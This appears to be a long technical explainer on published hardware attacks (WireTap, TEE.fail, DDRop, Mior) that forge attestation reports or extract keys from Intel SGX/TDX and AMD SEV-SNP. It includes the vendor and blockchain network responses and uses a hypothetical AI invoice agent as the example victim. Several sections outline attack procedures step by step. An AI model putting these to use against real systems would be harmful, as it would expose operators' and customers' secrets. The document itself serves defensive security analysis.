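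The same document describes how a server handed out a new seed during an earlier upgrade. A node sends an attestation report, and the server replies with a random nonce as a challenge. If the node returns a valid second report containing that nonce, the server sends the seed. Someone with a stolen attestation key can sign such a report for any nonce.

The WireTap team used a modified Quoting Enclave to forge a report for a Secret Network enclave. The test network accepted the enclave as a node and gave it the seed, which the researchers could use to decrypt contract data from across the network. They did not have to break into any existing node. An attacker could buy a suitable server, extract its key at home and then apply to join.

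Secret Network said the researchers had assured it that they attacked only the test network and took no confidential data from the main one. It also said the attack threatened only data privacy and could not affect funds.

The essay by Ritual's developer explains why sharing a secret across many operators is risky. If many operators run the same computation, one honest operator can notice a wrong result, so integrity improves as operators join. But confidentiality gets worse, because each additional operator who holds the secret is another place it can leak from. If each of 100 operators independently has a 1% chance of leaking the seed, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. This figure understates the risk for a network that admits anyone with a valid report, because an attacker can add a compromised machine instead of waiting for an existing one to fail.

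An agent's key service can create the same weakness. If the invoice agent's parts all used one secret to encrypt their messages and stored data, a forged report for the sub-agent that checks bank details would also expose the planner's and the tool server's data. With a separate secret for each part, the forged report would give an attacker only what that sub-agent is allowed to have.

### Results on Phala, Crust and IntegriTEE

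The researchers also attacked three other blockchain networks that relied on SGX. Phala, like Secret Network, ran smart contracts on confidential data. The team used forged reports to obtain the keys that encrypt this data, breaking its confidentiality.

Phala (2025) disputed that its live network was in danger. It said that a small group of nodes called gatekeepers held its master key, that it restricted who could become a gatekeeper, and that no new ones had joined since deployment. This can be true even though the experiment showed that Phala's software could not recognise a forged report, because the restriction could still prevent an outsider from presenting one to the gatekeepers. In that case, the list of permitted gatekeepers, rather than attestation, protected the master key.

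Crust is a storage network in which nodes use enclaves to prove that they still hold the files they agreed to keep. The researchers used the stolen key and a modified enclave to produce false proofs of storage. This broke integrity, since a node could appear to store files it had deleted. Having many honest operators does not help much here, because a proof of storage concerns one node's disk and other nodes have no result of their own to compare it with.

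The evidence for IntegriTEE is less specific. Secret Network listed it among the four networks from which the researchers extracted sensitive data, which suggests a loss of confidentiality. But the list also included Crust, where the main result was false proofs, so it does not establish which guarantee failed at IntegriTEE.

### The networks' immediate responses

Secret Network had begun to respond before the attack became public, since the researchers had notified the affected projects earlier in the year. Its statement describes three measures:

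- It stopped admitting new nodes, so a forged report no longer led to the seed.
- It drew up a list of known nodes that could remain.
- It replaced the seed in case someone else had already found the attack and used it.

The statement attributes all three measures to version 1.22 of the network's software, but *Mainnet Upgrade to 1.21*, the announcement of the previous version, already includes the new seed, as do the release notes. According to Secret Network (2025), the vote on that version closed on 11 September and the upgrade was planned for the same day, 19 days before WireTap's publication. The new seed was not purely a reaction to WireTap, since *Secret Network v 1.18*, an earlier upgrade proposal, had already promised one for later that year.

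The order of these steps matters because a new seed protects data only if the attacker does not receive it too. If the network changed the seed in version 1.21 and kept admitting nodes until version 1.22, someone with a forged report could have joined before the second update and collected the new seed. An attacker who had joined earlier might have received it as an existing member. A safer order is to close admission, remove unknown nodes and then distribute a new seed. Secret Network reported no evidence that anyone had stolen its seed.

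On 30 September, Phala stopped accepting new SGX machines and began shutting down the existing ones so that it could move to Intel TDX and Nvidia's confidential computing. It described TDX as hardened against physical attacks on the memory bus. Four weeks later, the WireTap researchers published an attack on TDX. Phala did not announce a new master key, which would have been unnecessary if the gatekeepers had never given the old one to an outsider.

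According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the attacked networks either moved to other hardware or added lists of permitted machines. None of those that published a response said it would stay open to anyone with a valid report. The WireTap team had recommended that networks require further permission before trusting a new node.

In *Upcoming Network Upgrades*, Secret Network's developers announced a ban on older Xeon E processors, which had reached the end of their support life. WireTap does not affect these processors, but unsupported processors stop receiving fixes for software attacks, which require no physical access to the machine. Keeping them would have exchanged one risk for another.

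### Data encrypted under the old seed

Secret Network's new seed did not protect the data already on the blockchain. Contracts used the new seed for whatever they stored after the upgrade, while the existing history stayed encrypted under the old seed. The developers called this "lazy" seed rotation and said they would return to full re-encryption in a future release. *Releases*, the change log of SCRT Labs, the company that developed the network, lists no such feature in any version up to 1.25.

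Full re-encryption would have helped only partly, because nodes could replace the old ciphertext on their own disks but not in copies that other people had made. Anyone with both the old seed and a copy of the old blockchain data could keep decrypting that data indefinitely.

The network had faced this problem before, in August 2022, when Intel disclosed two processor flaws that attackers could exploit with software to extract the seed. SGX.Fail's *How Stuff Gets eXposed* warned that a leak would reveal every private transaction since the chain began. Secret Network stopped registering nodes that October and later introduced a second seed. Older data was still encrypted under the first seed, so the network gave both seeds to every new node. If it still did so in 2025, a single forged report would have given an attacker access to data from both periods.

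The researchers who helped with the 2022 response could not determine whether anyone had carried out the attack. Decrypting a copy of public blockchain data leaves no trace on the network. An attacker with a forged report does have to register a node, but that node looks like any other. A network therefore has to decide whether to replace its secrets without knowing whether anyone has stolen them.

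An official re-encryption has since become very unlikely. *$SCRT is Moving to Arbitrum* (2026) announced that SCRT Labs would end its support for Secret Network on 1 September 2026. *Upcoming Secret Network 1.26 Upgrade* (2026) describes a community group's proposal for an upgrade that August to keep the network running without the company.

How well a victim can recover depends on what the stolen secret was used for. Crust could stop trusting the stolen key and demand new storage proofs from its nodes, which would reveal any missing files. The company with the invoice agent could change its database password, and the old one would stop working because the database checks the password at every login. But the company could not stop an attacker from reading supplier records already copied along with their encryption key.

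## TEE.fail: a stolen Intel key that also undermines Nvidia GPU attestation

Four weeks after WireTap, on 28 October 2025, the same group from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail. It extended their attack to DDR5 memory, and so to Intel TDX and AMD's newest processors. The researchers extracted a machine's Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), one level above the attestation key they had stolen with WireTap. They used it to present an unprotected computer as a confidential virtual machine with an attested Nvidia GPU, without attacking a GPU.

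### Recording traffic on faster memory

Like WireTap, TEE.fail records encrypted memory traffic with an interposer and looks up repeated ciphertexts in a dictionary to recover the one-time number used to create a signature. Chuang and colleagues built the DDR5 interposer from second-hand parts for less than $1,000 and recorded its signals with outdated logic analysers.

An Intel server needs at least eight memory modules to enable SGX or TDX. Eight DDR5 modules have sixteen channels, and the team's equipment could record only one, so the researchers worked out which addresses belong to which module and modified the host's operating system to place the data they wanted on the recorded channel. They also flushed the caches and controlled when the enclave ran to keep the recording synchronized with the program. An attacker who owns the machine can do all of this. According to *Physical integrity,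 attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by Ritual's developer, the attack took about 15 minutes, compared with up to 45 for WireTap.

The optional authentication codes that Intel describes do not prevent the attack. They detect changes to the data, but an interposer can copy the traffic without changing it.

### One enclave behind SGX and TDX

The Quoting Enclave creates its attestation key on the machine itself, so Intel has not certified that key directly. A second Intel-signed enclave, the Provisioning Certification Enclave (PCE), provides the missing link. It holds the PCK, and Intel has issued a certificate for the public half of that key. The chain, which the security company Safeheron also outlines, comes about in four steps:

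1. The Quoting Enclave generates an attestation key and asks the PCE to certify it.
2. The PCE confirms that the request comes from an enclave on the same machine. It then uses the PCK to sign a statement that links the new key to the Quoting Enclave.
3. The Quoting Enclave signs reports with the attestation key.
4. A remote verifier follows the signatures from the report to the attestation key, from there to the PCK, and from the PCK's certificate to Intel's root.

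This design lets a machine replace its attestation key without asking Intel for a new certificate. It also concentrates trust in the PCE, because SGX and TDX both depend on it.

The researchers recorded the PCE's memory traffic and recovered the PCK, which they report required only a single signing operation. TDX gives each virtual machine its own memory encryption key, but this does not protect the PCE, which is an SGX enclave whose memory is encrypted like that of any other enclave. An attacker can therefore break TDX attestation without accessing the memory of a TDX virtual machine.

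### What a stolen PCK allows

Like the provisioning key that Battering RAM extracted, a stolen PCK lets an attacker certify new attestation keys. Chuang and colleagues generated attestation keys outside any enclave and certified them with the stolen PCK. They could then use any computer to sign SGX and TDX reports with any contents.

A verifier cannot distinguish the forged attestation key from a genuine one. Intel's certificate for the PCK is genuine, and the PCK's signature on the attestation key is mathematically valid. The attacker skips only the PCE's check in step 2, which happens inside the machine and leaves no evidence that an attacker couldn't forge. If verifiers block one forged attestation key, the attacker can certify another, so they have to reject the PCK itself. In November 2025, Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject reports from the researchers'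 demonstration bot.

The attacked machine had the status UpToDate, the best that Intel's verification procedure can assign. The procedure uses version numbers in the PCK's certificate to compare a machine's firmware with Intel's current list. A forged report signed with a key from an up-to-date machine therefore receives the same status as an honest one, and a stricter version policy would not have excluded the forged report. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had previously extracted an attestation key from a TDX system with this status.

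Ritual's developer points out that one of the forged TDX reports contained nonsensical measurements and still passed verification as UpToDate. It passed because Intel's procedure checks that a certified machine signed the report and that the machine's firmware is current, but leaves the relying party to compare the measurement with the value it expects. A forger trying to deceive a particular customer would copy the expected measurement, which is often public.

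### What GPU attestation leaves to the virtual machine

A stolen Intel key undermines attestation of Nvidia's GPUs because of where the checks take place, even though the GPUs have their own keys and certificate chain. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) traces the attestation procedure on an H100, a Hopper-generation GPU.

Nvidia burns a secret identity key into each GPU during manufacturing. When the GPU starts, it derives an attestation key from a fused secret and measurements of its firmware, and signs a certificate for the attestation key with the identity key. A verifier program inside the confidential virtual machine checks the GPU's certificates and attestation report. The verifier uses its own copy of Nvidia's root certificate so a malicious driver cannot supply a false one.

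If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU into its ready state. By then, the driver, which also runs inside the virtual machine, has agreed on a shared secret with the GPU. Both derive keys from this secret to protect data crossing PCIe, the connection between processor and GPU.

That connection is better protected against replay than server memory. For each transfer channel, the processor and GPU keep counters that advance with every encryption, so an old message fails its check if an attacker resends it. Gu and colleagues found that some metadata crosses the connection unencrypted, and that an attacker might use it to reorder or repeat commands to the GPU. But TEE.fail did not need any weakness in the connection.

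The verifier program checks the GPU, but in this procedure the GPU does not check that the program runs inside a TEE. By itself, a valid GPU report shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU with approved firmware answered a particular nonce, but not whose workload the GPU is running or whether it is running one.

The relying party fills this gap by inferring from the processor's report that the workload runs on a protected GPU. If the TDX report is sound, the virtual machine runs the approved verifier program and driver. If that software is correct, it accepts only a genuine GPU and sends the workload there over an encrypted connection. Gu and colleagues warn that any compromise of the confidential virtual machine also undermines the GPU's protection. A forged TDX report is worse in one respect, because there may be no confidential virtual machine at all.

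### Borrowing another computer's GPU

With a forged TDX report, Chuang and colleagues could use a GPU attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. In outline, a dishonest operator would proceed as follows:

1. The operator extracts a PCK from any suitable Intel machine and uses it to certify a new attestation key.
2. The operator starts the customer's application on an ordinary computer, where the operator can read and change everything in memory.
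3. The customer sends a nonce. The operator writes a TDX report that contains the nonce, the expected measurement and the ordinary computer's public key, and signs it with the new attestation key.
4. For the GPU's part, the operator passes the nonce to a genuine Nvidia GPU in another computer, which returns a signed report.
5. The customer checks both reports, finds no fault and opens an encrypted channel to the public key in the TDX report. The channel ends at the ordinary computer.

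All the signatures in this exchange pass verification, but some of them come from the operator:

| Signature | Who made it | Genuine or forged |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's certificates for the GPU | Nvidia | genuine |
| GPU report | a GPU in another computer | genuine |
| Intel's certificate for the PCK | Intel | genuine |
| Certificate for the attestation key | the operator, with the stolen PCK | forged |
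| TDX report | the operator, with the new attestation key | forged |

Nobody checked that the attested GPU was connected to the computer running the workload. Software inside the confidential virtual machine should have done this, but the customer's only evidence that the software was running was the forged TDX report.

This attack defeats the methods that Secret Network and CENSUS used to tie the two reports together. Both methods depend on a value inside the processor's report, and an operator with a stolen PCK can insert whatever nonce or hash the verifier expects.

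A more informative GPU report would not solve the problem by itself either. If the GPU also signed the public key of the program at the other end of its encrypted connection, the customer could tell which program was using the GPU. But the customer would still need the processor's report to know whether that program ran inside a TEE.

Nvidia's keys stayed secret, so replacing them would not help. Revoking the borrowed GPU's certificate would take one working GPU out of service, and the operator could use another. The repair has to start with the Intel key, even though the customer may care mainly about the GPU, where the model runs.

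The researchers tested this on two applications built with dstack, Phala's toolkit for running software containers under TDX. One hosts Jupyter notebooks, which mix text with executable code, and the other is a front end for a large language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the researchers as saying that an attacker in this position can return false output as well as read the user's data. The invoice agent's planner might then act on answers from a model that the attacker had altered or replaced.

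### BuilderNet and Automata

A forged TDX report has the same effect on software that uses no GPU. The team's main example was BuilderNet, which builds blocks for the Ethereum blockchain. A block builder decides which pending transactions enter the next block and in what order. A builder that can see a large purchase coming can buy first and sell at the higher price, which is called front-running. BuilderNet runs the building software under TDX to prevent server operators from doing this.

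Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract configuration secrets from BuilderNet, which handles transactions worth millions of dollars a month, and front-run its users without detection. Ritual's developer reports that the test used a non-production instance, and that BuilderNet requires operators to get permission to join and keeps lists of allowed network addresses. The experiment is strong evidence against relying on TDX to restrain an operator who has already joined, but it does not show that a stranger with a forged attestation report could join.

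The exposure is wider when many projects share one verifier. The company Automata provides programs for checking Intel reports on blockchains and has deployed them on eleven main networks. Its verifier accepted a forged report that the researchers submitted on a test network. TEE.fail names three projects that lose their guarantees as a result, including ElizaOS, a framework for AI agents. Ritual's developer adds that several of Automata's users have further admission rules, such as lists of permitted enclaves or network addresses. Projects without such rules rely on the verifier alone.

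### Keys taken without forging a report

Intel could in principle rewrite the PCE and the Quoting Enclave so that they no longer leak their keys. To test whether that would be enough, Chuang and colleagues returned to Secret Network, whose nodes share one secret seed. They recorded the memory traffic of the network's own enclave on a node instead of using the stolen PCK to join as a false node, which would have been similar to their WireTap attack.

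They extracted a private key from the recording and used it to obtain the network's seed. The key was for ECDH (Elliptic Curve Diffie-Hellman), a method by which two parties agree on a shared encryption key. They did not attack either of Intel's attestation enclaves or need a forged report, so even a perfectly hardened Quoting Enclave would not have stopped them. Revoking the machine's PCK afterwards would not make the seed secret again.

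The result on AMD is similar. Ciphertext hiding, a feature of SEV-SNP on AMD's Zen 5 server processors, stops the hypervisor from reading a virtual machine's encrypted memory. AMD introduced it because attackers could use software alone to watch the ciphertext change. It does not stop an interposer from reading the ciphertext, and the encryption remains deterministic.

The team extracted a private ECDSA signing key from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptographic library, running inside a confidential virtual machine with ciphertext hiding enabled. They did so even though OpenSSL's signing code is constant-time. The key belonged to software inside the virtual machine and was not the VCEK, AMD's own attestation key.

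Press summaries can blur this distinction. The Hacker News quotes the researchers as saying that the keys they took from Intel and AMD systems included attestation keys "in some cases", but those cases were on Intel machines. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes TEE.fail's result on AMD only as a way around ciphertext hiding. The paper does report the theft of the secret behind the VCEK on AMD's older Milan processors, but by a different attack.

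An attacker with a VCEK could sign reports for virtual machines that do not exist. Stealing a guest's signing key lets the attacker impersonate only the service that uses it, and only until the service replaces the key, when the attacker has to repeat the attack. The theft can still be serious. Suppose the invoice agent's tool server proves its identity with a signing key, and its attestation report contains the matching public key. If an attacker extracts the private key, the report is still correct that a genuine AMD chip signed it and that the approved software is running. But the attacker can now use the private key to pass as the tool server, so the key service might send the payment credentials to the attacker.

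### Do physical attacks count?

Intel and AMD responded on the day of publication. Intel's announcement lists the fourth and fifth generations of its Xeon Scalable processors and the newer Xeon 6 as affected, but Intel still treats physical attacks of this type as out of scope. AMD plans no mitigation because it also considers such attacks out of scope, and it refers to a table of excluded attacks in its SEV-SNP paper.

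Intel can do little to fix existing processors. It told the researchers that a microcode update, which changes some of a processor's internal instructions, cannot alter the memory encryption engine. Sakurai doubts that new hardware will solve the problem soon, since client SGX resisted these attacks but Intel discontinued it, partly because of its performance. The researchers expect software countermeasures to be expensive.

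The vendors can fairly say that they never promised more. *Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025), which appeared four months before TEE.fail, notes that Intel and AMD both exclude sophisticated physical attacks, and concludes that users have to trust the place where a confidential virtual machine runs. Its examples of excluded attacks are microscope probing and fault injection. A hobbyist's interposer doesn't closely resemble either of these, and neither does Battering RAM's $50 board.

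Chuang and colleagues observe, however, that applications often use TEEs explicitly to avoid having to trust the operator. Chutes, a company that sells computing power for AI, says that asking users to take its word would defeat the purpose of building its service on a TEE. Schneier sides with these users and holds that physical access is exactly what secure enclaves are supposed to withstand.

Technical documents have encouraged this expectation. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* describes TDX as protecting virtual machines "from the host and physical attacks". As late as August 2026, *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* listed detection of replayed memory as a property of a TDX system with Nvidia GPUs. But in its own account of its memory protection, Intel does not promise to detect replays by an attacker with physical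 access. A customer who read only the first two documents could reasonably think they were protected against an interposer.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "operator", because a cloud operator both controls the hypervisor and has physical access to the servers. TDX and SEV-SNP restrict what the operator can do through the hypervisor, but the vendors leave customers to trust the operator with physical access. These protections are still useful against hackers who take over the host, other customers on the same machine and administrators who work remotely. *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, similarly treats the technology as a useful additional layer of defence with known vulnerabilities and no security certification.

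Ritual's developer argues that large cloud providers deserve more credit for physical security than blockchain projects usually give them. To attack a server in a guarded data centre, someone has to get the equipment past the guards, install it on a working machine and retrieve the recording, and several people would probably notice. Flashbots, the company behind the BuilderNet instance in the experiment, already relied on trust in cloud providers. Its *T-time attack analysis* (October 2025) assessed a different attack on TDX, which required control of the host. The analysis concluded that Flashbots' products were not directly affected, because the company hosts them with cloud providers it trusts not to tamper with the hypervisor. This policy is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that the hardware removes the need to trust the operator.

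Guards can protect only the machines on site, however, and an attacker can forge a report using a different machine. Suppose the invoice company runs its planner only in a well-guarded data centre with honest staff. Without entering the data centre, an attacker buys a suitable server, extracts its PCK at home and sends the key service a forged report for the planner. The key service checks the measurement, the firmware versions and the certificates, finds them in order and releases the planner's keys. The attacker can use the same PCK to sign a second forged report for the sub-agent in its SGX enclave.

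The vendors' condition that the hardware be physically secure therefore applies to every machine whose reports the verifier would accept. If the key service accepts any up-to-date Intel processor, that includes machines in private homes. Chuang and colleagues report that, since TEE.fail, several deployments have begun to check that a machine is in a secure cloud facility, or to release secrets only to individual processors on an approved list.

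## DDRop and Mior: forged measurements signed with keys that were never stolen

With WireTap and TEE.fail, an attacker extracts a key from an Intel machine and uses it to sign false reports on any computer. Two attacks published in 2026 forge reports without stealing a key. DDRop, from September, works on Intel TDX with DDR5 memory, and Mior, from November, works on AMD SEV-SNP. In both, the attacker replaces the measurement stored in the machine, and the genuine hardware signs the false value.

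In 2024, BadRAM forged measurements on AMD machines by replaying an encrypted measurement through a memory alias, and AMD responded with a check at boot. Of the two newer attacks, DDRop reaches the measurement by interfering with the memory bus, and Mior does so by changing settings inside the processor as it starts up.

### Making memory writes disappear

Battering RAM altered addresses on their way to a DDR4 memory module. DDR5 sends its commands in a different format, which makes altering addresses impractical. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) suppressed writes instead.

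A DDR5 module checks the commands it receives for transmission errors. When it finds one, it discards the command and alerts the processor. The DDRop interposer causes such an error during a write and blocks the alert. The module discards the write, leaving the old data in memory, and the processor continues as if the write had succeeded.

Suppose the invoice agent's planner keeps a list of suppliers and changes one entry from "approved" to "blocked". If the interposer drops that write, the planner will still see "approved" when it next fetches the entry from memory. The old ciphertext still decrypts correctly because neither the key nor the address has changed. Server TEEs lack freshness protection, so the processor cannot tell that the entry is out of date.

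Intel's optional authentication codes, which Battering RAM had considered robust against simple aliasing, do not detect a dropped write either, because the old data and its code both remain in the module and still match.

The parts for one DDRop system cost $159 in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly. The team is publishing the board designs, firmware and attack code, so anyone who copies the device can skip most of the development. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that the researchers call it the first active interposer attack on DDR5. It is also the first to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system, whereas TEE.fail only read data.

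DDRop is also easier to hide than TEE.fail, which needed bulky laboratory equipment and a slowed-down memory bus. DDRop's board is compact, runs at full DDR5 speed and takes minutes to install. An attacker who controls the hypervisor and the BIOS can carry out the rest of the attack in software. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that the board could get into a server through a technician with rack access, tampering during delivery, or a legal order.

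DDRop weakens one argument for trusting large data centres, which is that an attacker would have to bring in conspicuous equipment and come back for the recording. It needs only one short visit and produces no recording. Guards and inspections still make that visit harder than it would be in a private home.

### Old data in a new page table

A virtual machine uses its own memory addresses, and a page table translates them into physical ones. For an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor maintains this table. Under TDX, the TDX module maintains it instead, because a malicious hypervisor could swap pages or map one virtual machine's memory into another. The module encrypts the table with the virtual machine's own key. The hypervisor can only supply memory for the table and request that the module use it.

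DDRop attacks the moment when the module prepares a new part of the table:

1. The attacker starts a virtual machine under TDX and leaves chosen data in a page of memory, encrypted with that machine's key.
2. The hypervisor offers the page to the TDX module as a new piece of the virtual machine's page table.
3. The module writes empty entries to the page, so that the table starts without any translations. The interposer drops these writes.
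4. The processor later reads the page, decrypts the old data and treats it as translations.

The same key encrypts a virtual machine's data and its page table, so data the attacker prepared in advance can decrypt into valid page table entries. De Meulemeester and colleagues report that this step works every time. The attacker's virtual machine can then map its own memory onto any physical address in the server. The attack doesn't require a bug in the victim's software, and the hypervisor uses only its normal interfaces for managing protected memory.

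An attacker who can reach an address cannot always read its contents, because the processor still encrypts and decrypts with the key of the attacker's virtual machine. Memory that uses this key appears as plaintext, while another virtual machine's memory looks random.

The most useful target is the control structure, where the TDX module records each virtual machine's settings and launch measurement. A virtual machine normally cannot reach its own control structure, let alone another's. What an attacker can do with this access depends on the server's integrity mode. TDX has two modes, which Intel calls logical integrity (the default) and cryptographic integrity (which uses authentication codes).

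| Attack | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Switch another virtual machine to debug mode | works in 50% of attempts | prevented |
| Give the attacker's own virtual machine a false measurement | works | works |

Cryptographic integrity prevents the first attack. If the attacker's virtual machine writes to a victim's memory, the processor computes the authentication code with the attacker's key, so the code will not match when the processor reads that memory with the victim's key. The second attack stays within one virtual machine and one key, so there is no mismatch to detect.

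### Reading a victim through debug mode

TDX has a debug mode for developers that lets the hypervisor read and write a virtual machine's memory through an official interface. A flag in the control structure records whether the mode is on. Debug mode is off in production, and a relying party should reject any report that shows it on.

The attacker can write to the victim's control structure but does not have the victim's key, so whatever the attacker writes decrypts to noise. The attacker can still set a single flag by retrying, because each bit of the noise has a 50% chance of being one. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs two on average, and the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is 1 − (1/2)¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

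Once the debug flag is on, the hypervisor copies the victim's memory in plaintext through the debug interface. The attacker then restores the control structure's original ciphertext, which turns debug mode off and repairs the data around the flag.

Restoring the ciphertext does not require the victim's key, because the encryption is deterministic. Let c be the original ciphertext at some address, and let E and D stand for encryption and decryption with the attacker's key at that address. The attacker's virtual machine reads

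n = D(c)

which looks like noise, and saves it. Writing n back later produces

E(n) = E(D(c)) = c

so the memory again holds exactly what it held before. The attacker has saved and restored a block without ever understanding it.

Afterwards, the victim keeps running with its attestation status unchanged. Its measurement is still accurate because it is running the approved software. A verifier might catch the attack if the victim produced a report while the flag was on, but the hypervisor controls when the victim runs and can pause it during that time. In the invoice agent, the host could copy everything in the planner's memory, including the keys that identify the planner to the other parts, and the planner's next report to the key service would show nothing unusual.

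Cryptographic integrity is therefore worth requiring where the provider offers it, even though it stops only one of the two attacks.

### A backdoored virtual machine with an approved measurement

The second attack involves no victim on the same server. The attacker starts a virtual machine with a backdoor, and the TDX module records its true measurement in the control structure. The attacker's key protects this structure, so the altered page table gives the virtual machine plaintext access to it. The virtual machine overwrites the measurement with that of a legitimate program and requests an attestation report. The TDX module assembles the report from the control structure, and the server signs it as usual.

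A false launch measurement is enough to deceive a verifier, even though TDX splits its measurements across several values. The virtual machine's earlier software supplies the values for software loaded after launch. A verifier can rely on those values only because the launch measurement shows that the earlier software is sound. If the earlier software contains a backdoor, it can supply whatever later values the verifier expects.

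The result resembles a report signed with a stolen Provisioning Certification Key (PCK), but a DDRop attacker has to keep the altered server running, because only that server's hardware can produce the signature. The attacker also controls only the values that the attack overwrites.

These limits do little to protect a relying party. The attack works on an up-to-date machine, so the attacker has no reason to falsify the firmware versions, and the remaining fields are already correct. As with TEE.fail, the attacker can also use a server at home if the key service accepts any up-to-date Intel processor. With one such server, the attacker can pass off a backdoored virtual machine as any TDX program whose expected measurement they know.

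Hardening Intel's attestation enclaves against key theft would not stop this attack, because the local report is already false when it reaches the Quoting Enclave for signing.

### DDRop on AMD machines and the vendors' position

The Hacker News lists AMD's SEV-SNP and server SGX among the technologies that DDRop works against. De Meulemeester and colleagues say that DDRop can interfere with protected virtual machines on both AMD and Intel platforms, but they claim forged attestation only for Intel's TDX. DDRop is evidence that SEV-SNP's memory protection fails against a DDR5 interposer, but not that this interposer can forge an SEV-SNP report. AMD's reports may still be vulnerable to it, because BadRAM forged them by restoring old data, and a dropped write also leaves old data in place.

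The researchers coordinated disclosure with Intel and AMD before publication. Customers have little reason to expect a fix, because both companies kept interposer attacks out of scope when they responded to TEE.fail.

### How AMD's security processor reaches memory

Mior exploits the connections inside an AMD processor and does not need a device on the memory bus. The processor consists of several pieces of silicon that AMD makes separately and connects through a network called the Infinity Fabric. *Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* divides this network into two parts. The Data Fabric carries reads and writes between the processor's cores, the memory controllers and attached devices. The Control Fabric carries the settings that determine, among other things, where the Data Fabric sends those reads and writes.

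The BIOS and the hypervisor configure these routes. This is reasonable on an ordinary server, whose users have to trust both anyway. SEV-SNP is supposed to protect a virtual machine even if both are malicious, but AMD's design still lets them change the routes.

AMD's security processor uses the same network, so its writes to main memory reach the intended address only if the route is correct. If someone has changed the route, the security processor can complete every step of its start-up procedure and still leave the memory unprepared.

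One of those steps is setting up the Reverse Map Table, the record of page ownership that BadRAM edited through an alias. The table must contain an entry that protects its own pages. Without that entry, the hypervisor can rewrite the table and change the protection of every virtual machine on the server.

### Diverting the start-up writes to a graphics card

*Mior* (2026), the researchers' own summary of the attack, describes a change of routes that sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device under the attacker's control. The most detailed account of the tests is The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026). The team, from ETH Zurich, used a graphics card and proceeded roughly as follows:

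1. A modified BIOS leaves the processor's memory-routing settings unlocked.
2. The attacker changes the route so that writes meant for part of the Reverse Map Table go to the graphics card's memory.
3. The security processor sets up the table. Start-up finishes without errors, but part of the real table, including the entry that protects it, is still unset.
4. The hypervisor edits the table and removes the protections that stand in its way.

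The team chose a graphics card because they believe the security processor checks its writes by reading the values back. If the writes had vanished, the check would have failed. The card stores the values and returns them on request, so the check passes even though it is reading the wrong memory.

In the first test, the team enabled debugging on a confidential virtual machine whose owner had disabled it, then used the security processor's debug commands to read and change the machine's memory. All 1,000 attempts succeeded. If the attack's true failure rate were 0.3%, there would be only about a 5% chance of 1,000 straight successes, so the attack is very reliable on the tested system.

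In the second test, the team forged a report by starting a harmless virtual machine and a malicious one, then copying the first machine's measurement into the second. The malicious machine's attestation reports then contained the harmless machine's measurement and a genuine signature from the security processor. If the invoice agent's tool server ran on a host attacked this way, the key service could release the payment credentials to a backdoored copy of the server.

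Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding turned on. That feature only keeps the hypervisor from reading ciphertext, whereas Mior gives the attacker plaintext through the debug commands.

All 1,000 successes came from one processor, an AMD EPYC 9135 (Zen 5). The researchers consider Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors potentially affected but did not test them, because they had no system of either generation whose BIOS they could change. Without those tests, customers cannot know whether these older machines are safe from Mior.

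*Mior* calls the attack software-only because nobody has to touch the memory modules, but the attacker still needs a modified BIOS and a suitable device. The device is a small obstacle in AI servers, which usually already contain graphics cards or similar accelerators. The BIOS is a larger obstacle for an intruder who has taken over only the hypervisor, but a dishonest cloud provider installs the BIOS itself and could modify it without much difficulty.

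AMD cannot dismiss Mior as it dismissed the interposer attacks, because SEV-SNP is meant to withstand a malicious BIOS. The researchers write that "AMD explicitly distrusts the UEFI", the modern form of the BIOS. The Hacker News reports that AMD lists a version of the SEV firmware dated 12 August 2026 as a fix, and planned to give server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December. Embedded processors will get fixes later. Customers have to get the BIOS update from their server's maker.

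### Earlier attacks on the same table

Researchers at ETH Zurich had already broken the set-up of the Reverse Map Table twice. In October 2025, they published RMPocalypse, an attack that exploited a gap in protection while the security processor was still preparing the table. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* describes the flaw as a race condition, where the outcome depends on which of two operations happens first. An attacker's write made at the right moment stayed in the finished table.

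*RMPocalypse*, the researchers' page on the attack, reports that a single eight-byte overwrite eventually compromises the whole table. The team used it to forge attestation, enable debugging, read and write encrypted memory, and replay a virtual machine's saved registers. The flaw therefore exposed data as well, though it was in a table meant to protect integrity.

Fabricked followed in April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'*. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde (2026) changed the routes in the Infinity Fabric so that the security processor reported a successful start-up even though the table had not been set up properly. The attack ran entirely in software and let them read and write anywhere in a victim's memory and forge attestation reports.

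AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* traces a flaw of this kind to the security processor's firmware, which did not check that certain routing settings were locked. AMD says the flaw affects some Zen 5 products and rates its severity 5.9 out of 10, with a high impact on integrity and none on confidentiality. The confidentiality rating seems inconsistent with the paper, whose attack reads the victim's memory. A customer who used the bulletin to decide how urgently to update could underestimate the danger to secrets.

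Mior resembles Fabricked, but the researchers say the flaws are separate and that AMD's fix for Fabricked does not affect Mior, which also worked on firmware that predates the fix. The ETH Zurich group has also described BreakFAST, in which the attacker redirects the security processor's writes to other components on the chip and takes over the Control Fabric.

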